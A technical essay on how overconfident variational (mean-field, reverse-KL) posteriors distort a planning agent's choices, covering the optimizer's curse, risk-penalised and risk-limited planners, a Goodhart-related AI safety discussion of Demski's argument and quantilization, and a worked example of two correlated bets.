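# Overconfident variational posteriors and the actions a planner chooses

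## Variational inference and the planners that use it

Variational inference is a method for approximating the beliefs that Bayesian statistics prescribes, used when calculating them exactly would take too much computing time. Statisticians mostly use it to describe data. A planning agent needs beliefs about the results of each possible action, and it can get them from the same approximation.

Suppose a program sets the fertiliser mix on a farm. The farm has records for ten seasons, and the farmer spread two fertilisers in equal amounts every time. The program can repeat the equal mix or switch to either fertiliser alone. The records determine the combined effect quite well but contain almost no information about how much each fertiliser contributes, and either could account for all of it. A full Bayesian analysis would preserve this uncertainty. An approximation that treats the two effects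 as independent cannot represent that if one is strong, the other is weak, and the usual method of fitting it makes both effects look well known. The program may then rate a switch to one fertiliser as only somewhat riskier than the equal mix. Whether planners in general tend towards actions whose risks the approximation understates depends on how the approximation errs and how the planner uses the resulting posterior.

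### The exact posterior and why it is out of reach

Write θ for the unknowns, here the two effects. Bayesian inference starts from a prior p(θ), a probability distribution over θ before any data arrive. The likelihood p(data | θ) is the probability of the observed data under each possible θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it totals one:

p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) p(θ) / p(data)

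The left-hand side is the exact posterior, though it is exact only relative to the chosen prior and likelihood. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2022), in *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule*, list three assumptions behind it: that the prior is worth taking into account, that the likelihood describes the process that produced the data, and that enough computing power is available. Variational inference is used when the third assumption fails, and it does not help an agent whose model of the world is wrong.

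For most models, the denominator of Bayes' rule takes too much computation to evaluate exactly. This denominator, p(data), is called the evidence, and it is the integral of p(data | θ) p(θ) over every possible θ. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, give the example of a model in which each of n observations comes from one of K clusters with unknown centres. The evidence is then a sum over all Kⁿ ways of assigning observations to clusters. With five clusters and a hundred observations, the sum has about 8 × 10⁶⁹ terms. A few models avoid this problem. Linear regression with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise has a closed-form posterior, which makes it the natural model for comparing exact and approximate beliefs.

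The older way to avoid computing the integral is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk over values of θ that in the long run visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Variational inference is usually faster but lacks MCMC's guarantee of being exact in the limit. Blei and colleagues would use MCMC on a small data set that took twenty years to collect, and variational inference on a billion text documents. A planner that has to revise its beliefs after every action is often closer to the second case, even when it has little data, because it has little time.

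### Reverse KL and the evidence lower bound

Variational inference replaces the integral with a search. The user picks a family of simple distributions and looks for the member q that lies closest to the exact posterior; this member is the variational posterior. "Closest" needs a definition, and the standard choice is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL. With p(θ) in the next few formulas short for the exact posterior,

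KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(θ) log [ q(θ) / p(θ) ] dθ

The divergence is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise. At first sight the definition is useless, since it contains the very posterior that nobody can compute. But the posterior equals p(data, θ) / p(data), and the unknown denominator does not depend on q. Substituting this into the formula and rearranging gives

log p(data) = KL(q‖p) + ELBO(q)

where ELBO(q), the evidence lower bound, is the average of log p(data, θ) − log q(θ) over draws of θ from q. The name comes from the fact that KL is never negative, so the ELBO can never exceed the log evidence. The left-hand side is a fixed number. Pushing the ELBO up therefore pushes the divergence down by the same amount, and the ELBO involves only the prior, the likelihood and q, all of which are available. It also splits into the average log-likelihood of the data under q, minus the divergence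 of q from the prior: a good q explains the data without straying further from the prior than it has to.

If q could be any distribution, the minimiser would be the exact posterior. Knoblauch and colleagues use this fact to describe variational inference as the same optimisation over a smaller set of distributions. On that view, the approximation error comes from restricting q to a simple family. Failures of the optimiser add to this error. When Blei and colleagues fitted a clustering model to images, they ran the optimiser from ten random starting points, and each run finished at a different value of the ELBO.

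The integrand of the divergence, q log(q/p), shows what the restricted search gives up. If q puts appreciable mass in a region where p is close to zero, the ratio q/p is huge and the region adds a large positive amount to the divergence. If p is exactly zero there, the divergence is infinite. If instead p has plenty of mass in a region and q has almost none, the integrand there is close to zero because q multiplies the logarithm, however much posterior probability the region holds. The omission still raises the divergence, because q must total one and the missing mass has to go elsewhere, but the increase is finite and often small. A q that cannot match p everywhere therefore achieves a lower divergence by concentrating inside the bulk of p than by extending past its edges.

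Forward KL swaps the roles of the two distributions:

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(θ) log [ p(θ) / q(θ) ] dθ

Forward KL averages the log ratio of p to q over the exact posterior p. It is therefore infinite if q has no mass in a region where p does, but it penalises q only slightly for putting extra mass where p has little. The Gaussian that minimises forward KL has the same mean and covariance as the exact posterior. Most practitioners still minimise reverse KL, because averaging over p requires samples from p, which they are using variational inference to avoid.

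Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, calls reverse KL exclusive and zero-forcing, and forward KL inclusive. Recent work on language models, such as *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), calls reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering. Reverse KL is called mode-seeking because, when a posterior has several peaks, the best simple q may cover one peak and ignore the others, sometimes including a peak that represents a disaster.

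### Alpha-divergences

The two directions of KL are points on a continuum. Hernández-Lobato, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Black-Box α-Divergence Minimization*, write the alpha-divergence between p and q as

D_α(p‖q) = [ 1 − ∫ p(θ)^α q(θ)^(1−α) dθ ] / [ α(1 − α) ]

The α-divergence tends to reverse KL as α → 0 and to forward KL as α → 1. Conventions vary, and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* uses the opposite one, with reverse KL at α → 1, so a value of α is hard to interpret without knowing which convention is in use.

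Minka uses a slightly more general formula, in which p and q need not integrate to one, that makes the penalty for an omission explicit. Setting q to zero at a point x incurs a penalty of p(x) / (1 − α). At α = 0 the penalty is p(x), the density that q leaves out, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. Minka also shows that a low penalty can make q too narrow. If p consists of a hundred identical Gaussians in a row, which together form a plateau, the best single Gaussian under a zero-forcing divergence is only as wide as one of them.

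Even a cautious agent has two reasons not to simply choose a large α. The first, noted by Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, is that with α ≥ 1 a simple q stretched across several peaks can put substantial probability in the valleys between them, where the exact posterior has little. In their experiments with neural networks and other models, an intermediate value such as α = 0.5 usually predicted better than either end of the range. The second reason is computational. *Variational Inference with Tail-adaptive f-Divergence* (2018) states that larger α improves coverage of the peaks but that large values are problematic to use in practice.

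No single divergence is best for every purpose. When the family is a poor fit to the posterior, Minka thinks an exclusive divergence is the safest choice, since an inclusive one may not converge. When the fit is middling, the choice should depend on how the approximation will be used. He tested a use closely related to planning, which is estimating the probability that a quantity exceeds zero. He drew 210 random mixtures of two Gaussians, fitted a single Gaussian to each at various values of α, and compared the true and fitted probabilities. The average error was smallest at α = 1. The exclusive divergences did worse because they tended to put all the mass on one side of zero. If the quantity is an action's payoff, such a fit misstates the probability of a gain by putting it near zero or one.

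### The mean-field family

The other half of the method is the family from which q comes. The commonest is the mean-field family, whose members treat the unknowns as independent:

q(θ) = q₁(θ₁) × q₂(θ₂) × … × q_d(θ_d)

The term "mean-field" comes from physics, where a single average field replaces the combined pull of many particles on any one of them. A less restrictive version, the block mean-field family, keeps the dependence within chosen groups of unknowns and drops it between groups. A Gaussian over a million unknowns with a full covariance matrix Σ has about 5 × 10¹¹ separate variances and covariances to store and fit, while the mean-field Gaussian, whose covariance matrix S is diagonal, has only a million variances.

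A member of the family can take any shape along each unknown separately, but the member that minimises reverse KL still gets each unknown's spread wrong. Blei and colleagues illustrate this with a long, thin, tilted Gaussian posterior in two dimensions. The fitted q has the right mean. To match the spread of each unknown, q would have to be a wide round blob lying mostly off the thin ridge, where p is nearly zero and reverse KL heavily penalises mass. So q contracts until it fits across the ridge. The two effects in the fertiliser example have a posterior of this shape, and the mean-field q is overconfident about each of them. The size of the error depends on how strongly the unknowns are correlated.

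Most warnings about variational inference rest on this picture, which describes parameters. A planner compares payoffs, which may depend on many parameters at once. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) accept the usual account for parameters but show that in linear regression the same q overstates the predictive variance (the variance of the predicted output) for inputs that resemble the training data. On the farm, the program would overestimate the uncertainty about the equal mix and underestimate it for the alternatives.

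Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles are also common where agents learn from large data sets. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. It predicts by averaging the outputs of many weight settings drawn from that distribution. The exact posterior over the weights is almost always intractable, so practitioners commonly fit a mean-field Gaussian. A deep ensemble is a handful of ordinary networks trained separately from different random initial weights, and the disagreement among their outputs is the measure of uncertainty. Ordinary ensemble training does not minimise a reverse KL to the posterior, so a finding about mean-field networks does not necessarily apply to ensembles.

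### Three ways to act on a belief

Nothing in the ELBO refers to actions. The usual procedure first approximates the posterior for general purposes and then picks the action with the lowest expected loss. In *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani object that this ignores how the approximation can worsen the choice of action. They propose fitting the approximation with the decision in mind. Blei and colleagues are less concerned, noting that an understated variance may be acceptable, depending on the task. For a planner, this depends on the rule that turns beliefs into actions. Let u(a, θ) be the payoff of action a when the unknowns take the value θ.

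A risk-neutral planner, whose utility u(a, θ) is the payoff itself, picks the action with the highest average payoff over q. In the standard theory, the posterior affects the choice of action only through expected utility (Morais and Pillow, 2022, *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*). If the payoff is linear in θ, its average depends only on the mean of q, so a planner with the right mean chooses the same action as it would under the exact posterior, even if the variance is wrong. The mean is often right, since Han and Yang prove in *Statistical Inference in Mean-field Variational Bayes* (2019) that in regular parametric models, with many data and a smooth likelihood, the mean-field mean agrees with the exact posterior mean up to a negligible term.

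This protection doesn't extend to curved payoffs, such as the yield of a crop that suffers from too much fertiliser as well as too little, because the expected payoff then depends on the variance as well as the mean. The mean itself can also be wrong when the posterior is far from Gaussian. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) fits a mean-field Gaussian to a banana-shaped distribution in which x is standard normal and y is normal around −2x². The true mean of y is −2 and its standard deviation is 3, but the fitted values are about −0.4 and 1. If y were the payoff of an action, even a risk-neutral planner would expect only about a fifth of the true average loss.

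A risk-penalising planner may maximise the expected payoff minus λ times the payoff's standard deviation, where λ sets its caution, or maximise the expected payoff among actions whose estimated chance of harm is below a limit. Under either rule, an error in the variance directly affects the decision. If the approximation shrank every action's standard deviation by the same factor, the first rule would act as if λ were smaller. The planner would take more risk, but the actions' relative uncertainties would still be correct. Uneven shrinkage is worse because it unduly favours the actions whose uncertainty the approximation understates most. Where the approximation overstates uncertainty, the planner passes over actions that are in fact safe.

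An exploring planner uses its beliefs to decide which actions to try. The best-known method, Thompson sampling, draws one value of θ from q, takes the action that would be best if that value were true, observes the result, updates q and draws again. When q is wide, the draws vary and the planner tries different actions; as q narrows, it settles on one. The variance of q therefore affects which data the planner collects. If q is too narrow from the start, the planner may settle on an inferior action after a few trials and rarely collect the observations that would have changed its estimate. A q that is too wide leads to some extra trials of poor actions.

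## Choosing the best-looking action under exact and approximate beliefs

A planner that estimates the value of every available action and chooses the one with the highest estimate will tend to overestimate the value of its choice. This happens even if each estimate is right on average, because an action can rank first due to an error that inflates its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. An approximate posterior adds more errors to the estimates, and the planner may also favor actions whose estimates are inflated by those errors.

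### The optimizer's curse

Let μ(i) be the true value of option i and V(i) its estimate. By "true value" Smith and Winkler mean the expected value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. The estimates are unbiased if, whatever the true values are, V(i) averages out at μ(i). Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that choosing by such estimates still leads to disappointment. Let i* be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

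V(i*) − μ(i*) ≥ V(i*) − μ(j) ≥ V(j) − μ(j)

The first inequality holds because no option is truly better than j, and the second holds because no option has a higher estimate than i*. The right-hand side averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages zero or more.

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when all n options have the same true value and their estimates have independent standard normal errors. The planner then picks the option with the largest error, whose expected size is

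∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) the probability of a value below x. The integral comes to about 0.85 for 3 options, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If the errors have a standard deviation of 200 kg per hectare, a program that compares three equally good fertiliser mixes will overestimate its choice by 170 kg on average. The growth is slow. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the upper bound √(2 ln n), which is only 5.26 for a million options.

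Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. Suppose three options have true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. When Δ equals one standard deviation of the errors, the planner picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54. In their correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) attribute the original article's figure of 0.22 for this expected disappointment to a faulty simulation.

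Shared errors also reduce the expected disappointment. If two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount, the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time when the errors are independent. When the errors always coincide, it is too high only half the time and the expected disappointment is zero. A variational planner computes all its action values from a single q, so some of its errors will be shared and will not change the ranking of the actions.

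A planner can overestimate the value of its chosen action and still choose well. Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is the over-optimistic forecast. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomised experiments, separates the overestimate of the selected treatment from regret, which compares only true outcomes and is zero whenever the best treatment is selected. If all options are equally noisy and equally promising beforehand, the one with the highest estimate still has the highest expected value.

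The choice itself can go wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) describes ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of these nine labels reads 60, so a planner that chooses by the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

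Smith and Winkler's remedy is to put a prior on the true values, treat the estimates as noisy data, and rank the options by their posterior means. For the boxes, take a normal prior with mean 45 and standard deviation 5, and treat the dice noise as normal with its actual variance of 66.5. The posterior mean for the box marked 60 is then

45 + [25 / (25 + 66.5)] × (60 − 45) ≈ 49.1

and the planner correctly prefers the certain 50. With a prior standard deviation of 6 the same formula gives 50.3, and the planner takes the noisy box after all. The remedy depends on the prior.

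### Why an exact posterior removes the disappointment

When the prior and likelihood are correct, the remedy works completely. Let D stand for the data, and let

v(a) = E[ u(a, θ) | D ]

be the expected payoff of action a under the exact posterior. The planner searches through the actions in any way it likes and settles on a*. Its choice can depend only on D, perhaps with some randomness that carries no information about θ. Given D, then, choosing a* reveals nothing more about θ, and

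E[ u(a*, θ) | D ] = v(a*)

Subtracting one side from the other and averaging over D gives

E[ v(a*) − u(a*, θ) ] = 0

The expected disappointment is zero as long as the expectations are finite. This holds for any number of actions and does not require normal distributions or independent errors.

This is consistent with Ben-Haim's proof because the two results average over different things. A similar apparent conflict puzzled a reader of Gelman's post. The curse concerns an average over possible estimates with the true values held fixed, while the second proof holds the data fixed and averages over the true values according to the posterior. The second average is the relevant one for a planner's forecasts, because a planner has the data but not the true values.

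For example, suppose each option's true value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate adds an independent standard normal error. The correct posterior mean is half the estimate, but a planner that wrongly believes the true values have a standard deviation of 2 will multiply the estimate by 0.8.

| Options searched | Average top estimate | Average true value of that option | Disappointment, raw estimate | Disappointment, correct posterior mean | Disappointment, prior too wide |
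|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0 | 1.38 |

All three planners choose the same option and differ only in their forecasts. With the wrong prior, the disappointment again grows with the length of the search. A prior that was too narrow would instead produce pleasant surprises, because the planner would discount good estimates too heavily. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy because the analyst must first obtain these distributions.

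The proof also covers risk if u(a, θ) is defined as one when action a causes harm and zero otherwise. If a planner only takes actions whose exact posterior chance of harm is at most 1%, it will cause harm at most 1% of the time on average, however hard it searches for actions that meet that limit. Ordinary confidence intervals lack this property because, as Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) point out in *Inference on Winners*, selecting the best-looking option makes its interval unreliable.

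### The error that the search selects

Now give the planner a variational posterior q. Write ṽ(a) for the expected payoff under q, and split it into the exact value and an error:

ṽ(a) = v(a) + e(a)

The proof above still applies to the v(a) part at whichever action the planner picks, so the planner's expected disappointment is exactly E[e(a*)], the average error at the chosen action. Even if the errors average zero over all actions, the expected disappointment is still positive if the planner tends to choose actions with positive errors.

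It does tend to. Let a_p be the best action under the exact posterior and a_q the best under q. Since a_q wins under q,

v(a_q) + e(a_q) ≥ v(a_p) + e(a_p)

and rearranging gives

e(a_q) − e(a_p) ≥ v(a_p) − v(a_q) ≥ 0

So for any data set, the approximation overestimates the expected payoff of the action it selects by at least as much as it overestimates that of the action the exact posterior would have selected. The same line shows that the planner loses at most the difference between these two errors in exact expected payoff. An error that is the same for every action therefore causes no loss, and if no error exceeds ε in size, the loss cannot exceed 2ε, however many actions the planner searches.

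Such errors need not be random, so collecting more data or rerunning the fit may not remove them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) makes this point about predictive models, splitting their estimates in the same way into a true value and a residual. In its example, a treatment can have any intensity between 0 and 1, and its benefit rises in a straight line to a peak just short of full intensity, then falls steeply to zero. If the benefit peaks at 100 at intensity 0.99, a straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited noiseless data, has a root-mean-square error of only about 6. The optimiser picks full intensity, where the line predicts a benefit of 99.5 but the true benefit is zero. Checking the result by fitting a second line to fresh data would not reveal the error, because the two lines would be identical.

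They also simulated assigning refugees to cities, in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. A standard method, which optimises a fitted model of employment and then evaluates the result with such a model, estimated gains of around 60%. The errors they study come from misspecified or heavily regularised models, whereas e(a) comes from approximating a posterior. In both cases, the optimiser can exploit a small region where a generally accurate estimate is badly wrong.

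### Errors in the mean and errors in the spread

An error in the mean payoff can mislead any planner, whereas an error in its spread matters only to one that uses the spread. Write the risk-penalising planner's score as m(a) − λ s(a), with m(a) the mean payoff and s(a) its standard deviation, and let m̃(a) and s̃(a) be the same quantities under q. The error in the score is

[ m̃(a) − m(a) ] + λ [ s(a) − s̃(a) ]

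The second bracket disappears for a risk-neutral planner, because λ is zero. For a cautious planner, each unit by which q understates the standard deviation adds λ to the score. The inequality from the last section applies to scores as well as payoffs.

Suppose action A has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 under the exact posterior, but a standard deviation of only 1 under q. Action B has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1 under both. With λ = 1, the exact scores are 6 for A and 8 for B, so the cautious planner should choose B. Under the overconfident q, the scores are 9 and 8, so it chooses A, as a risk-neutral planner would under either posterior.

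### How a planner that overlooks risk comes to seek it out

A planner that misses a risk does not necessarily favour risky actions. Suppose one action in twenty carries a danger that q misses, and the danger is unrelated to how good the action otherwise looks. A planner using q will choose a dangerous action about one time in twenty, as it would if it chose at random. It will favour dangerous actions only if something in the search pushes it towards them, which can happen in three ways.

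Using q can lead the planner to a worse action when the payoff rises in the region where q is overconfident. Suppose the planner chooses a dose a with expected payoff a and exact standard deviation a²/2, and λ = 1. The exact score, a − a²/2, peaks at a dose of 1. If q halves every standard deviation, the score becomes a − a²/4 and peaks at a dose of 2, where the exact score is zero, compared with 0.5 at a dose of 1. The payoff already favors larger doses, and q halves the uncertainty penalty that would limit them.

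Even without any such reason, the planner can favour actions whose risk q understates, if the error varies between actions. Suppose all the actions have the same mean payoff and an exact standard deviation of 1, but q reports standard deviations that scatter normally and independently around 1 with a spread of 0.2. The risk-penalising planner picks the action with the smallest reported standard deviation, which averages 0.69 among 10 actions, 0.50 among 100 and 0.35 among 1,000. So q tends to be overconfident about the chosen action, even though it is right on average across all the actions. The planner loses nothing here, since all the actions are equally risky. It loses when the riskier actions are also the ones whose risk q understates most. Whether they are depends on the geometry of the posterior, as the case of two correlated bets shows.

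The third way involves a limit on risk, and underestimating the standard deviation does harm when that limit binds. If the planner maximises expected payoff subject to at most a 1% estimated chance of falling below some floor, and actions with higher payoffs also carry higher risks, it will choose an action at the limit. With normal payoffs, an estimated 1% chance puts the mean 2.33 standard deviations above the floor. If q's standard deviation is half the true one, the mean is really only 1.16 standard deviations above the floor, and the real chance of falling below it is about 12%. If the most profitable action instead had an estimated risk of one in a million, the same error would make its real risk about 0.9%, which is still within the limit.

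### Is a posterior just another proxy?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises it. AI safety researchers have asked whether an agent can avoid this problem by being uncertain about its goal, spreading probability over many candidate utility functions and maximising their weighted average. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, argues that this does not fully solve the problem. Each candidate is a somewhat wrong proxy for what people want, and he says that so is a weighted mixture of them. The mixture may remain a good proxy under more optimisation, but he sees no reason to expect it to do so under unlimited optimisation.

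This is too strong as a general claim about mixtures. An exact posterior is a mixture made up almost entirely of false hypotheses, yet the proof above shows that its forecasts hold up however many actions the planner searches, because its weights are right. Demski agrees that maximising the expectation is objectively best if nature draws the true utility function from the agent's distribution and the agent has modelled the evidence correctly. His main objection is that no real agent meets these conditions. An agent is a small part of the world, so its hypotheses may not include the truth, and if they don't, Bayesian learning does not guarantee calibrated estimates.

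Even a designer with a perfect prior may be unable to compute the posterior. The agent then maximises an estimate of the ideal expected value, and this estimate is a proxy in Demski's sense. Adding a distribution over the estimate's error helps only if that distribution is accurate, so the same problem arises again.

The gap matters most when proxies differ in reliability. Suppose true values are standard normal, and each action's score is its true value plus a normal error. The error's standard deviation differs between actions and is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 3.3. An exact Bayesian who sees only the scores would expect a true value of about 0.6 from an action scoring 1.5, but only about 0.2 from one scoring 10, because a score that high almost certainly comes from a very noisy action. It would therefore prefer the action scoring 1.5. An agent that approximated the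 errors as normal with one common variance, even the correct overall variance, would always choose the action with the highest score.

Demski suspects that heavy optimisation must break an approximate posterior. He is right if the error e(a) grows without bound towards the extremes of the action space, as it can in directions where the agent has little data. If the error stays small across every available action, the 2ε limit applies and more search does no further harm.

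Demski also argues that if one of the candidates is the true utility function and its weight is below one half, the optimum may sacrifice it completely to satisfy the others. With a weight of 0.4, for instance, the agent will accept a fall from 1 to 0 under the true function for a rise from 0 to 1 under all the rest. This is correct, but it does not conflict with the proof. An agent with correct weights would forecast an average payoff of 0.6 from the trade and receive it on average. Its expected disappointment, which is an average over possible worlds, is therefore zero, even though it receives a payoff of 0 in the world where the sacrificed function is the true one.

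Demski favours adding calibrated learning and quantilization to plain Bayesian maximisation. In calibrated learning, the agent corrects its estimates if they turn out systematically too high or too low. This acts directly on E[e(a*)], but he notes that it is unreliable for extreme values the agent has rarely met. In quantilization, the agent picks at random from the top fraction of actions instead of taking the best one. With 1,000 equally good options and standard normal errors, a random pick from the top tenth is overestimated by an average of about 1.75, against 3.24 for the top option, and the first figure hardly grows as the list gets longer. An agent with an exact posterior would lose expected payoff by quantilizing and gain nothing in return.

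Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticising, replied that an agent is likely to sacrifice the true function only if that function's value is roughly linear in resources. If the value falls steeply once some essential feature is lost, even a small weight on the true function can protect it. For example, if an action loses 100 under a hypothesis with a weight of 0.02 and gains 1 under all the others, the expected loss of 2 outweighs the expected gain of 0.98. A mode-seeking approximation may remove this protection by reducing the weight to almost nothing.

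## A portfolio of two correlated bets

With two correlated bets and a Gaussian posterior, a mean-field fit understates risk most for the riskier portfolios. The Gaussian case is relevant to other models too. With enough data, the posterior of a regular parametric model is close to Gaussian, and Zhang and Yang prove in *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation* (2023) that the mean-field fit also becomes close to Gaussian, even when the model is wrong.

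### Fitting independent Gaussians to a correlated one

Let the exact posterior over d unknowns be Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and let q be Gaussian with mean m and diagonal covariance S. The reverse KL between them is

KL(q‖p) = ½ [ (m − μ)′Σ⁻¹(m − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹S) − log|S| + log|Σ| − d ]

where the prime marks a transpose, tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and |S| is the determinant of S. Only the first term contains m. It is zero at m = μ and positive everywhere else, so the fitted mean is exact.

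Because S is diagonal, each variance Sᵢᵢ enters only through its own piece, ½[(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ Sᵢᵢ − log Sᵢᵢ]. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Sᵢᵢ = 1 / (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

Restricting q to Gaussians gives the same answer here as searching over all products of independent densities, as Giordano, Broderick and Jordan note in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2017).

The quantity 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ is the variance that would remain in θᵢ if we knew the exact values of all the other unknowns. We don't know them, so q is overconfident about any unknown that is correlated with the rest. With two unknowns of variance 1 and correlation ρ, the formula gives 1 − ρ².

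Because the mean is exact, a risk-neutral planner whose payoff is linear in the unknowns still chooses correctly, however strong the correlation is.

### How much to stake

In this invented example, θ₁ and θ₂ are the payoffs per unit staked on two bets, perhaps on two firms that sell to the same customers. Each payoff has a posterior variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The planner chooses stakes a = (a₁, a₂), where a negative stake is a bet against the firm, and receives a·θ. The example's figures follow from the formula above.

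The mean-field variance of each payoff is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Since q treats the payoffs as independent, it assigns that same variance to every portfolio of unit length. The exact variance depends on the portfolio's direction. Along (1,1)/√2, where the planner backs both firms, it is 1.9, ten times the mean-field figure. Along (1,−1)/√2, where one bet hedges the other, it is 0.1, so the mean-field figure is 1.9 times the exact value. The factor by which q understates a portfolio's variance is therefore proportional to the exact variance.

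Suppose that the planner maximises

a·μ − ½ a′Σa

The planner here penalizes the variance, whereas the planner in the earlier sections subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation. Doubling the stakes doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so under the earlier rule a planner with no budget would stake either nothing or as much as it could. The variance grows with the square of the stakes, so penalizing it leads to a finite bet. The best stakes are Σ⁻¹μ, but a planner that uses q stakes S⁻¹μ.

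| Mean payoffs μ | Best stakes | Best score | Mean-field stakes | Score the planner expects | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.526, 0.526) | 0.53 | (5.26, 5.26) | 5.26 | −42.1 |
| (1, −1) | (10, −10) | 10 | (5.26, −5.26) | 5.26 | 7.8 |
| (1, 0.8) | (1.47, −0.53) | 0.53 | (5.26, 4.21) | 4.32 | −34.0 |

When both bets look equally good, the mean-field planner stakes ten times as much as it should. It correctly predicts an average payoff of 10.5, because its posterior mean is exact, but it predicts a standard deviation of 3.2 when the true value is 10.3.

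In the last row, the planner that ignores the correlation gets the direction of one bet wrong, as well as the size of its bets. It backs both firms because both have a positive mean payoff. The exact planner backs the first firm and bets against the second, because this cancels most of the risk of backing the first and lowers the expected payoff only slightly.

### Why the two errors differ so much

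In the middle row, the planner makes the opposite error and underuses the hedge, but it still collects 78% of the best possible score. Let k be the exact variance divided by the mean-field variance in the direction of the bet. In the first two rows, the planner stakes k times the best amount, and its true score is k(2 − k) times the best score. The expected payoff grows in proportion to k and the penalty in proportion to k². A stake that is too small therefore forgoes some of the gain, but once k exceeds 2 the planner does worse than if it had not bet.

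In the hedged direction, k equals 1/(1 + ρ), which never falls below one half, so the planner gets at least three quarters of the best score. In the common direction, k equals 1/(1 − ρ), which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The planner breaks even at ρ = 0.5 and loses beyond that. At ρ = 0.99, its loss is 9,800 times the best score.

Under q all directions are equally risky, so q does not favour the common direction, and the mean payoffs alone decide which way the planner bets. The exact covariance would have steered it away from (1,1). Without that correction, the planner's average score falls. If the vector of mean payoffs has the same length as in the first two rows but a direction drawn uniformly at random, a planner with the exact posterior scores 5.26 on average. The mean-field planner's expected score under q is also 5.26, but its actual average is −17.2.

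Which direction carries the large variance depends on the data. With a negative correlation, as in the fertiliser example, the two directions swap roles.

### The same bets under a limit on risk

A planner may instead refuse any bet whose estimated chance of a loss is above, say, 2%. Suppose a bet along (1,1)/√2 has a mean payoff of 1. Its exact standard deviation is √1.9 ≈ 1.38, so the chance of a loss is 23%. Under q the standard deviation is √0.19 ≈ 0.44 and the chance is 1.1%, so the planner accepts the bet. Staking less would not reduce the chance of a loss, because it shrinks the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor.

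The hedged bet along (1,−1)/√2 with the same mean has a true chance of loss of 0.08%, but under q it is again 1.1%. If the common bet's mean rose slightly to 1.1, its estimated chance of loss would fall to 0.6%. A planner that picked the bet with the lower estimate would then choose a 21% chance of loss over a 0.08% chance.

### More unknowns make it worse

Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, work out the mean-field fit for n unknowns that all have the same correlation ε with one another. If each has variance 1, its mean-field variance is

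(1 − ε)(1 + (n − 1)ε) / (1 + (n − 2)ε)

For large n this approaches 1 − ε, so the error in each unknown taken singly levels off. The exact variance along the common direction, in which the planner backs every bet equally, is 1 + (n − 1)ε and keeps growing. Dividing one by the other shows that q understates the common risk by a factor of (1 + (n − 2)ε)/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.9 the results are:

| Unknowns | Mean-field variance of each | Exact variance, common direction | Factor of understatement | KL divergence per unknown |
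|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 10 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 9.1 | 82 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.101 | 90.1 | 892 | 0.03 |

With ten bets that each have a mean payoff of 1, the mean-field planner expects a score of 45 and gets about −3,600. The best possible score is 0.55.

The correlation doesn't have to be strong. Once ε exceeds 1/n, q understates the variance in the common direction by more than a factor of 2, and the planner would do better to stay out. This error is easy to miss. With a hundred unknowns and pairwise correlations of only 0.1, the mean-field variance of each unknown is just 9% too low, which most analysts would call a good fit, but q understates the variance of the common bet by a factor of 12.

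The last column of the table is stranger, since the divergence per unknown falls as the planner's error grows. Margossian and Saul's analysis explains this. They prove that for a Gaussian posterior the mean-field fit never overstates the variance of any unknown, and that it understates at least one if there is any correlation. They then compare the entropies of the two distributions. Entropy measures the uncertainty about all the unknowns jointly, and for a Gaussian it rises with the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance. Writing H for entropy and C for the exact correlation matrix, the gap is

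H(p) − H(q) = ½ log( Σ₁₁Σ₂₂…Σₙₙ / |S| ) − ½ log( 1/|C| )

The first term, called shrinkage, is the entropy q loses because its variances are smaller. The second, called delinkage, is the entropy q gains because it leaves out the correlations. Correlations reduce the entropy of p because each unknown carries information about the others. For the ten bets, shrinkage is 10.99 and delinkage is 9.26, so they nearly cancel.

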